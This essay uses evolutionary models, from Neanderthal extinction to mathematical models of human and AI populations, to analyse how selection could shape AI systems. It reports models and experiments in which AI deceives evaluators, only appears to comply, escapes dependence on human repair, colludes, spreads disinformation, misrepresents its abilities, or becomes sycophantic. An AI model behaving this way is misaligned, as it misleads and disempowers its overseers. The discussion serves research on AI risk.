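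In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) tested whether this explanation could work. They modified the Lotka–Volterra equations so that each population's carrying capacity depends on its culture. In the model, better techniques feed more people, who produce and preserve more techniques. Either species by itself can therefore stay small with simple culture or large with advanced culture, even if the two are equally intelligent.

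Suppose a region can support 100 individuals with simple culture or 300 with advanced culture, and each individual of one species takes up half a place that the other species could have used. A population of 300 with advanced culture then takes up 150 of the other species' places. If the other species has simple culture, it has only 100 places, so it dies out there. Both species would survive if each individual took up less than a third of a place. The species in this example differ only in their starting culture, so Neanderthals would have replaced modern humans if the cultures had been reversed.

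In Gilpin and colleagues' model, a small group of modern humans was more likely to displace a larger Neanderthal population when culture changed slowly compared with population growth. This is probably because a small group can't maintain advanced techniques for long, and slow cultural change gives it time to grow before it loses them. An early cultural lead therefore helps most when culture changes slowly, which is the opposite of what the argument from speed would suggest.

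A later version by Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, adds movement across a landscape. In this version, modern humans may arrive in two waves. The first is sparse and lives alongside the Neanderthals, and the second has more advanced culture and displaces them. Both versions leave out interbreeding, which certainly happened, and cultural copying between the species, which may have happened.

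Two other teams built models in which Neanderthals disappear even though modern humans have no cultural advantage. In the model of Kolodny and Feldman (2017), *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, bands die out at random, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over the territory. Neither species is better at anything, but new bands of modern humans keep arriving from Africa, and no new Neanderthals arrive. Modern humans can therefore resettle Europe each time they die out there, while Neanderthals cannot. Kolodny and Feldman compared the model with an overlap of 12,000 years between the species. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, the data rule the model out only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

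In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthals without any modern humans. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and made mates harder to find when numbers were low, an example of what biologists call an Allee effect, a disadvantage of being few. In a population of 1,000, lengthening the average gap between births from three years to four caused extinction within 10,000 years in all ten runs. Living hunter-gatherers have gaps of 2.3 to 5.4 years. Inbreeding alone threatened only groups of about 50.

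Small numbers alone don't easily explain why Neanderthals survived for more than 300,000 years and then died out just after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive for a very long time by luck, and that modern humans may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from each other. The second answer is more convincing, but it makes modern humans part of the cause again. Currie and Meneganzin (2022) accept that population size was very probably critical but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, since competition and environment help determine population size.

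In the neutral models, one population can replace another without being superior, so replacement alone is not evidence of superiority. The models also show a danger that doesn't depend on adaptation speed, because a population that keeps receiving reinforcements can survive bad luck that would wipe out the other. AI lineages have this advantage as long as developers can restore saved weights.

Most people outside Africa get between 1% and 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Across more than six billion people, that is equivalent to roughly 100 million Neanderthal genomes, over a thousand times as many as existed when Neanderthals were alive and numbered at most 70,000. Neanderthals could be called successful by the number of copies of their DNA, even though they died out 40,000 years ago.

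### Farmers and foragers in Europe

Farming people from what is now Turkey began to spread through Europe about 8,500 years ago, advancing by about a kilometer a year on average. They and the local foragers were the same species with much the same brains, so their spread is a cleaner test of the effects of a cultural difference. Farming fed many more people per square kilometer, and the cemeteries of early farmers contain a much higher proportion of 5- to 19-year-olds, a sign of high birth rates.

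Ancient DNA shows that the first farmers of central Europe descended largely from migrants, with little local ancestry, so most local foragers did not keep their land by copying the farmers. Yet the foragers lasted much longer than archaeologists had expected. Ruth Bollongino and colleagues (2013) studied bones from the Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany where both foragers and farmers buried their dead. Chemical traces of diet showed that, more than 2,000 years after farming reached the region, some of these people lived on farm produce and others largely on freshwater fish. The fish eaters' maternal DNA was typical of foragers.

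The two societies were less separate than those results implied. In 2017 Mark Lipson and colleagues analyzed whole genomes from the cave and found that some people had about half forager ancestry and one fish eater had about three-quarters. Across much of Europe, forager ancestry among farmers rose again in the millennia after first contact.

The outcome varied by place. In Denmark, Morten Allentoft and colleagues (2024) found that farmers replaced the foragers about 5,900 years ago with very little mixing. About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe largely replaced those farmers. In the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, by contrast, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues (2025) found that about half of people's ancestry was still forager up to 3,000 years later than elsewhere on the continent. These people adopted some farming, but the fishing and hunting were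 good and the ground was poor for crops. Like the conifers, they held out where the faster competitor had the smallest advantage.

### Groups that vanish while their members live on

A culture can disappear even though most of its people survive. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson showed this in 1995 with anthropologists' records of warfare and migration in New Guinea. Groups there often broke up after a defeat. Some members were killed, but most usually fled to relatives and allies in other groups, where they or their children adopted the local customs.

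The share of groups that disappeared ranged from about 2% to 30% per generation. If no new groups formed, half would be gone in about two generations at the highest rate and 34 at the lowest. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread if it did so only because groups with it replaced groups without it. They considered this too slow to explain many of the changes in recorded history. Customs spread much faster when people imitate a successful neighboring group before it defeats them.

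Companies, professions and governments face the same choice when they compete with others that use AI better. At the New Guinea pace, the badly adapted ones would take 500 to 4,000 AI generations to fail, although companies can go bankrupt faster than tribes are defeated in war. Copying what works takes years. When a firm fails, its employees can usually join another, if the surviving firms still hire people.

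### Copying without interbreeding

Some slower human populations survived contact with faster ones by copying them, and this carries over to AI more directly than the other ways they survived. People can study an AI system's methods and adopt them. Foragers who took up farming could farm as well as anyone because they had the same kind of brain, but a person who learns a new strategy from an AI system may still be unable to carry it out a thousand times faster or run ten thousand copies at once. Copying can therefore close a gap in method, but if the AI's advantage is speed or cost, people can only use the machine, and they then depend on whoever controls it.

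Interbreeding between foragers and farmers has no direct counterpart in the case of AI. A forager woman who married a farmer had children who belonged fully to the growing population and carried half her genes. Nobody can have a child with an AI system, and the joint human-AI lineage that Rainey imagines would need many generations to form. AI systems do inherit culture from people, since developers train them on human writing. If AI replaced humans entirely, it might preserve a good deal of what people had thought and written, much as living people preserve Neanderthal DNA. But there would be no human descendants to benefit from the change, whereas the forager woman's grandchildren could eat the food that farmers grew.

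## Mathematical models of humans and AI as interacting populations

Unlike foragers and farmers, humans and AI systems can't interbreed, but each can affect how fast the other multiplies. People build and repair the data centers that AI systems run in. AI systems can make people richer and healthier, or use up things that people need. In 2026 several researchers put effects like these into equations, as Tyler Cowen had asked in 2023. The most detailed attempt is *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, in which Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would favor AI that helps humans, and whether humans would survive alongside it.

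### Why an AI lineage might gain from helping people

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance is a fixed quantity of computing power, and instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as a model family. An instance can use everything it earns to make more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behavior. Or it can give up part of its earnings to provide a service to humans, such as public health work, which they call aligned behavior. The aligned share is the fraction of a lineage's instances that provide such a service. "Aligned" here describes what a system does for humans, whatever its goals are.

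Helping humans is by itself a losing strategy for an AI lineage. If the help makes people more numerous and better at maintaining computers, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing. Only the helpful lineage uses resources to help, so it falls behind. A lineage can need humans and still gain nothing from being kinder to them than its rivals are. Butler's hope that machines would be kind to us because they need us is therefore incomplete.

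Lo and Zhao's solution starts from the fact that the instances of a lineage share weights, hardware and power supplies, so one failure, called a shock, can disable all of them. Humans then restore some instances, and they may prefer the aligned ones, which have helped them. They restore an aligned instance with probability s, called targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, humans restore only aligned instances, and if s is 0.5, they make no distinction. A lineage may also be able to restore some instances without human help, which is called autonomous restoration.

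Helping humans then works like insurance for a lineage, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) explain in *Alignment by Socialization*. Suppose only copies that complete a task reproduce in 80% of generations, and only copies that follow a rule of conduct reproduce in the other 20%. A single copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always does the task. But if every copy does the task, the whole lineage dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though the average copy then reproduces only 68% of the time.

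### How much help selection favors

Let p be the probability of a shock in any AI generation, and let c be the fraction of its offspring that an instance gives up by helping. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has m offspring and an aligned one has m(1 − c). After a shock, humans can restore h_H offspring for each instance they choose to help, and the lineage can restore h_A for each instance by itself. If f is the aligned share, the lineage's long-run growth rate per AI generation is

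I(f) = p × ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − cf)]

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one disastrous generation can undo many good ones. A higher aligned share increases the first term, which covers shocks, and reduces the second, which covers normal times. Growth is highest where the gain from slightly more help equals the loss:

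p(2s − 1)h_H / [(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] = (1 − p)c / (1 − cf)

Solving for f gives the aligned share that selection favors:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Selection favors no help if the result is negative and full alignment if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage loses by working for protection that humans also mistakenly give to instances that did nothing. The third reflects the lineage's ability to look after itself.

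Suppose shocks happen in 2% of AI generations and helping costs 10% of an instance's offspring.

| Targeting accuracy | AI's own restoration capacity, relative to humans' | Favored aligned share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | More than about 20% | 0% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0% |

Even in the first row, where AI depends completely on humans and humans never make a mistake, four-fifths of the instances do nothing for people. In the third row, which matters most for the argument about displacement, selection stops favoring helping people once AI is only a fifth as good as humans at repairing itself.

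Humans can do much better by rewarding helpful instances in normal times as well. With perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration, a reward equal to 5% of a normal generation's offspring doubles the favored share from 20% to 40%. A 10% reward makes up for all the offspring an instance loses by helping, and selection then favors full alignment. This holds even if AI can restore itself, so rewards can still work after AI stops needing humans for repairs, as long as humans have something that helps AI multiply.

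### How AI could stop needing human repair

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can invest in self-repair or in helping humans, and selection favors whichever gives more protection for the resources spent. The favored aligned share therefore drops straight to zero once self-repair becomes even slightly more productive than helping humans.

AI's dependence on humans could also weaken without any new technology. Suppose human engineers can repair only a fixed number of machines after a shock. If the AI population becomes ten times larger, the human help available to each instance falls to a tenth. An AI whose own capacity was 3% of what humans could offer it would then have 30%, which is past the limit in the table. This applies to repairs that take effort for each machine, but not to a software patch, which can serve every copy at once.

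Human targeting could disappear too. Someone has to check which AI systems really helped, and everyone benefits from the result, including people who didn't make the effort of checking. If the benefits are shared equally, selection among humans eliminates those who check. Checking can survive if those who do it get an extra benefit, but only if enough people already check to influence how AI behaves.

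### Where speed enters

The favored share depends on how long an AI generation is, because p and c are measured per generation, even though the formula doesn't contain the number of AI generations per human generation. Fewer shocks strike per generation when generations are shorter, so insurance is less valuable to a faster lineage. For example, if AI generations became half as long while shocks struck as often per year, p would fall from 2% to 1%. If helping still reduced each generation's offspring by 10%, the favored share would fall from 20% to 10%.

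Speed has a more direct effect on how common AI becomes. Without any human help, a self-directed lineage grows at the rate

γ_A = p × ln h_A + (1 − p) × ln m

per AI generation. Let M be the number of AI generations in one human generation, and let γ_H be the rate at which the human population would grow without AI. If M × γ_A is greater than γ_H, AI can outgrow humans without their help.

Suppose an AI lineage grows by 2% in a normal generation and can restore half of its instances after a shock, which again has a probability of 2%. Its growth rate is about 0.0055 per AI generation. If the human population grows by 25% per human generation, the AI population needs at least 41 generations in that time to outgrow it. At the low end of Lo and Zhao's range, 25 AI generations, the AI population grows by only 15% and shrinks relative to the human population. At the high end, 120 generations, it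 grows by 94%. The growth rate per AI generation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the number of generations.

In the model, whether humans suffer when AI outgrows them depends on the share of AI activity that is aligned. Aligned activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. The required share is the aligned share at which human growth would just stop once AI was extremely common. If an AI population that always helped would eventually add 0.5 to the human growth rate per generation, and one that never helped would subtract 0.5, the required share would be about 28%, since γ_H is 0.22.

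If selection favors more than the required share, both populations grow without limit. With these numbers, AI speeds up human growth only if the aligned share is above 50%, and slows it if the share is between 28% and 50%. If selection favors less than the required share, the human population shrinks toward zero. In the example, the lineage can restore half its instances. If humans could restore all of them, AI would have half of human capacity, far above the limit of a fifth, so selection would favor giving no help. The human population would eventually shrink by 24% per generation.

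A favored share of 10% or 20% would not save humans in this example either. Selection can favor some help for humans, but less than they need to survive.

### When AI cannot restore itself

If a lineage cannot restore itself autonomously, h_A is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so γ_A is too, and no number of AI generations per human generation can make up for it. A single shock would eliminate the lineage if humans did not help, however fast it had been growing.

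Lo and Zhao prove that such an AI population can't drive humans to zero in the model. The proof assumes that AI's influence on human growth has an upper limit, and that the capacity to repair AI systems disappears if humans do. This dependence protects humans in the same way that it protects the hosts of a parasite that can't live anywhere else. In one simulation, selection favored an aligned share of 20% when humans needed 32%. As AI became more common, the human population fell, and so did its capacity for repair. Each shock then destroyed more of the AI population, until it collapsed. The human population then recovered, and the AI population grew back after it.

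The theorem gives humans only limited protection. It rules out a permanent decline toward zero, but it allows the human population to fall very low before AI collapses. The equations treat population size as a continuous quantity, so in the model humanity could recover from any number above zero, whereas a real population of a few hundred people might die out by chance. The theorem also covers only population size, not income or political power.

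AI systems may well learn to recover from software failures long before hardware failures, because code alone can restart a program, but replacing a burned-out electrical transformer requires manufacturing and delivering a new one. "Autonomous" therefore covers abilities that could arrive decades apart, but the model combines them in a single number.

### A race that luck can decide

The model becomes less predictable when AI can restore itself and human repair capacity depends on the size of the human population. More people can offer more help after a shock, so AI gains more by helping them beforehand, which lets the population grow. The same feedback can also make the population shrink.

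Lo and Zhao simulated this with a 10% shock probability, a 20% cost of helping, and 98% targeting accuracy. The lineage could restore half of its instances by itself. The favored aligned share could reach the 32% that humans required only if AI's own capacity fell below about 17% of human capacity. That could happen only if the human population grew enough before AI became so common that its harm outweighed natural human growth.

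Humans won this race within 10 human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. All the runs had the same starting populations and relative speed, and differed only in when shocks occurred. In one run that humans won, AI suffered five shocks during the first human generation, and the favored share passed 32% in the fourth. In one run that humans lost, AI suffered only one shock in the first generation and became common too soon. Frequent early failures of AI could therefore help humans by giving them time. AI's speed is what makes this a race, but the winner could not have been predicted from the speed ratio alone.

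### What happens after human control ends

Lo and Zhao also consider a period in which humans decide which AI systems may multiply, as they mostly do now. Harsh penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favor AI that only appears to comply. If control instead produces AI that really is helpful, but humans then give up control and restore all instances without distinction, helping puts a lineage at a disadvantage and brings it no benefit.

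If shocks are rare and full alignment carries a 5% disadvantage, a fully aligned lineage keeps about 95% of its size relative to a self-directed one in each AI generation. After one human generation, which is 50 AI generations, it keeps about 8% of its initial relative size (0.95⁵⁰). It would keep 28% if a human generation spanned 25 AI generations, and only 0.2% if it spanned 120. Faster AI generations therefore make the loss happen sooner in human time.

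The change can also be much slower. In other simulations, humans kept preferentially restoring helpful instances after control ended, so selection still favored some alignment, though less than before. The average aligned share stayed at 87% or higher through the first human generation, but it was falling toward 48%, 38% or 20%, depending on the settings. Humans could not survive at 20%. The median time to get close to the final value was 600 to 2,200 AI generations. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations, or 300 to 1,350 years. Lineages with slightly different aligned shares grow at nearly the same rate, so selection separates them very slowly. People who saw AI behave well for a whole generation after control ended could wrongly conclude that it would continue to.

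Later training can undo good behavior more directly. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that first learns from human rewards when to follow a rule and when to complete its task, and is then trained with rewards only for the task. The more experience with humans the agent has had, the more task-only training it takes to reverse what it learned. Reversal is easier if the agent forgets old experience, but even an agent that remembers everything may occasionally break the rule long before its usual behavior changes.

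Fast AI generations help humans in one part of Lo and Zhao's model. People can keep the skills to manage without AI, but this takes time and effort, and the skills are useful only when AI fails. If AI fails with a fixed probability in each AI generation, more AI generations mean more failures in a human lifetime, which gives people more reason to keep those skills. In their example, humans stay independent enough to control AI if there are at least 13 AI generations per human generation at a failure rate of 1% per AI generation, or at least 64 at a rate of 0.2%. Very reliable AI might therefore be more dangerous to human control than AI that breaks down every few years.

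### Selection, inherited learning and directed search

Estimates that adjustment takes centuries assume that lineages never change their behavior and that the population changes only because some lineages outgrow others. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare this Darwinian process with Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation, in which a lineage can improve itself. Their model measures how soon one population adapts after its environment changes, and it does not include humans.

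In one example, a population divides its members between two actions, and the best division changes from 40% taking the first action to 60%. When this change happens, one individual in 10,000 already follows the new pattern. The population counts as adapted once it has recovered 99% of the growth it was losing by behaving in the old way.

| Kind of evolution | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
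| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | Better-adapted individuals leave more offspring | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn a tenth of what they still lack, and pass it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | They also try one variant, which closes up to half of the remaining gap | 6.2 |

Natural selection is so slow here because it first has to multiply a very rare type. If that type were ten times rarer, this would take roughly 28 more generations. The other two processes avoid the delay because badly adapted individuals can improve.

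The ranking holds in the long run only if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the remaining gap in each generation, where Δ is the growth advantage of those already adapted. In the example, this threshold is 7.8%. If individuals learned only 5% of what they lacked in each generation, natural selection alone would eventually produce faster adaptation than the Lamarckian process.

Trying more variants makes agent-directed evolution faster, but with diminishing returns. Trying ten variants per generation reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. Even with an unlimited number, it would take three generations, because the best variant can close only half of the gap per generation. Running 10,000 agents at once may therefore add little speed when a problem allows only limited progress per step.

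All of this assumes that the system tests its variants against the right goal. Suppose the best division is still 60%, but a faulty test gives 80% the highest score. Starting from 40%, the system improves until it reaches 60% and then gets worse, although its test score rises in every generation. At 80%, it loses about 0.105 of growth per generation, compared with 0.081 at the start. More search brings the system to the same final error sooner, which leaves people less time to notice.

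Natural selection can eventually correct the population if some lineage still behaves correctly, because that lineage grows faster. But smaller errors take longer to remove. Once selection is well under way, reducing the population's lost growth by a factor of 100 takes about 22 generations if the faulty target is 80%, but about 430 if it is 65%. Selection also favors whatever helps the population grow, which may not be what humans want.

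### When AI systems design their successors

Harris models a more radical form of self-improvement, in which each AI program designs its successors, which may be quite unlike it. He represents evolution as a tree with endless branches, where each program leads to new programs and never back to an old one. Humans can't choose which descendants a program designs, but they decide its fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants get.

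A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success in this model. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A has more offspring than B at first, but after ten generations A's line has 3 members for every copy it started with, and B's has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth factor the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. It is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's.

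Fitness does not have to rise over time in this model. If each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation, and there are no better programs to select. Survival of the flattest is a biological case in which selection also fails to maximize immediate fitness. People who argue from speed usually assume that AI will keep improving given enough generations, but Harris shows that this requires an extra condition.

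His condition, called locking, is that every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies of itself. The population then can't lose a good design by producing worse ones. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest fitness any reachable program can have. Developers do something similar when they save old weights and keep running a model that works.

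Locking, the same condition, guarantees that deception rises along with ability when evaluators can be fooled, even if deception adds relatively little to fitness. Harris assumes that fitness is the sum of two independently evolving parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Suppose ability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 3. The highest possible fitness is then 13, and a population can reach it only by having the maximum of both.

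Harris suggests that objective tests, such as performance on a computing task, would remove the selection for fooling people, though AI systems might still find ways to cheat on such tests. His assumption that ability and deception evolve separately is doubtful, since a more capable system can probably deceive better.

The model leaves out several things that could change these results. Its AI systems don't communicate, combine parts of different designs or adjust to what humans do. It also has no human population, so it addresses loss of control but not extinction or unemployment.

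### A model that starts from mutual benefit

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) draws on ecological mutualism to model the physical, psychological and social effects that link humans and AI systems. In the model, each side supplies things the other needs, conflict reduces the benefits, and governance keeps the relationship within bounds. The paper derives conditions under which the two sides settle into the same stable state wherever they start.

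In his simulations, moderate governance led to stable coexistence in which neither side dominated. With too little, one side could dominate or both could get stuck in a relationship that benefited them little. Too much could prevent useful development. These results depend on how he defined costs and benefits, and he did not fit the simulations to real-world data, so a government can't use them to determine how much regulation is enough.

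Lo and Zhao point out that Chakraborty studies whether a mutually beneficial relationship is stable, while they ask whether selection would produce and maintain one. A stable balance between two populations gives little reassurance if a new kind of AI can gain by upsetting it.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

Lo and Zhao's equation for human growth is the weakest part of their model. In it, helpful AI makes the human population grow and self-directed AI makes it shrink, but the paper doesn't explain how. South Korea's low birth rate shows that people can become richer and healthier while having far fewer children, so an AI that served people well might still leave them less numerous. The model also assumes that the human population would always grow without AI, which is no longer true in many countries. Finally, it has no carrying capacity, so both populations can grow forever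 without competing for land or electricity, the kind of competition that the Lotka–Volterra equations describe.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that instances act independently. A lineage can insure itself only if some of its instances help humans while others don't. If all instances act alike, selection favors either full alignment or none. With the 2% shock probability and 10% cost used above, and perfect targeting, full alignment wins only if AI's own restoration capacity is below about 0.6% of human capacity, instead of 20%. If AI can't restore itself at all, targeting accuracy must be at least 99.4%, instead of about 86%. Copies of one model often behave very similarly, so these stricter limits may be closer to reality, but a lineage that met them would help humans with all its instances instead of a fifth of them.

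The model also has no governments or companies. It treats the willingness to check on AI as a trait that people inherit, so checking disappears when those who do it have fewer children. Real societies often pay for public goods through taxes, and they can change a law in much less than a generation. But companies may make things worse, because after a failure a developer will restore the AI that earns it the most money, whether or not that AI benefits humanity. If profit and public benefit are only weakly related, targeting accuracy in the model's sense could be close to 50%, a level at which selection favors no help.

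Most of the results about human survival also assume that AI reaches the favored aligned share immediately, but Lo and Zhao estimate that this could take 12 to 45 human generations through selection alone. AI systems that learn or search for improvements could adjust much sooner, but they might then also anticipate what humans will reward, and the model doesn't include such anticipation.

Nobody has measured the main parameters. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with shock probabilities from 0.1% to 5% and costs from 2% to 50%. They assumed that AI could not restore itself. Without rewards from humans in normal times, selection favored enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. A reward worth 20% of normal offspring raised this to 36%, and more favorable ranges for four parameters raised it to 99.7% even without rewards.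 These percentages mostly reflect the choice of ranges, so they are not probabilities that humans will survive. The shock probability is especially uncertain because there is no record of failures that wiped out every AI instance humans did not restore.

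## Selection among AI systems in experiments and in use

Since 2024, several teams have put language models under selection and recorded what changed. Their experiments show which traits spread under a given kind of selection, and some of those traits would make it harder for people to stay in control. But none of the experiments includes humans competing with AI, and nobody has measured how often whole AI lineages fail or how much they lose by helping people.

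### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on language models that closely resembled one on bacterial evolution. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, all the agents had to solve the same problem without a calculator. They had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

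In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule or their own results, so they couldn't plan for either.

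To break even, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time in the first market and to write no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the start, agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so the average agent was losing just over 200 units a round in both markets and would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
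| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The figures are averages over ten runs per condition. In the condition without selection, the program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but an agent's success did not affect whether it was removed or copied. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it may well mean that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If so, up to half of the gain in the first market came from rewriting rather than selection. The share was probably less than half, because fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt there, so Claude did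 much less rewriting.

The fall in accuracy in the second market is better evidence of selection, because it went against this drift and nothing in that market penalized accuracy. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high without selection (0.78), so the correlation comes from the model, not the market. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. By selecting for short answers, the market removed the written steps that made answers correct. Late prompts included "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

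Pilgrim and colleagues compare these cheap, useless agents to the selfish AI that Hendrycks describes. But humans wrote the market's rules, including payment for wrong answers, and most customers would stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. In the terms of the 2026 dispute, the humans were careless breeders. The experiment would be more realistic as a model of markets where buyers can't easily check what they get, such as legal or medical advice. Both populations had the same 25 rounds to adapt, and whether people got anything useful depended on the payment rule.

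### Cooperation, persuasion and bidding

Pilgrim's agents never dealt with one another. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, using models now long out of date, in which groups of 12 agents played a donation game. Each agent began with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents met in new pairs, and one member of each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an agent that keeps its units while others give does better still. Donors could see how much their partner had given in the previous round, and how that partner's own partner had behaved before that. After each game the richest six agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

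Over ten generations, average wealth rose reliably only among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell slightly among those that used GPT-4o. Even among Claude agents, cooperation grew substantially in only three of five runs. In each of those three, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. As in the Red King game, a small difference at the start seems to have determined where the population ended up.

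Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of a partner's. Claude agents rarely did this and generally ended up richer. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters and ruined each other.

Selection may not explain all of Claude's success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so some of the increase could come from how Claude writes strategies. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a condition without selection, so Pilgrim's team added one.

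Cooperation among AI agents also differs from cooperation with people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different firms might collude on prices, and Yingtao Tian (2026) has since found that two agents in a simulated market can collude when another model gives them strategic advice. If AI agents become good at cooperating with each other, Hendrycks's worry that groups of AIs could beat groups that include humans becomes more plausible.

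In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a simulated audience to select among texts written by AI. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the texts for falsehoods and other harms.

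With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou's abstract reports this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but doesn't show how rare such posts still were. Llama's sales pitches won 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

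Two of the results don't fit the idea that lying makes a model's texts more popular. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, and Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in popularity. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the harm may come from the extra training itself. The gain in persuasiveness does seem real, because people who compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

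Zonghao Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Ying's agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on how they had done. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. No agent died or left offspring, so this is closer to learning within a lifetime than to natural selection. Pilgrim's agents evolved a bad habit while knowing nothing about their market, whereas Ying's developed one by reflecting on theirs. Preventing AI from planning would therefore block only the second route to such habits.

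### Selection inside training

Developers also train single models with a kind of selection, in which the population consists of possible answers instead of models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes this process exactly. George Price published it in 1970 to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

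ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over all the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. The last term accounts for changes in an answer's trait score. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer's text, because a flattering answer stays flattering however the model changes.

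Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8, the share that agree rises to 60%, and the covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.1. The rise is the same whether the grader rewarded agreement or something that happened to go with it. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads because it happens to go with what is rewarded. A trait that no answer shows can't spread, since selection needs variation.

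One experiment trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included one of the four options as another person's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong suggestion too.

For a model that can't do the sum, following a suggestion that is right half the time gives a 50% chance of success, while picking one of the other three options at random gives about 17%. At 25% reliability, the suggestion is no better than a guess. The grader never rewarded deference itself, but deferring to suggestions that were better than a guess made the model more likely to be correct.

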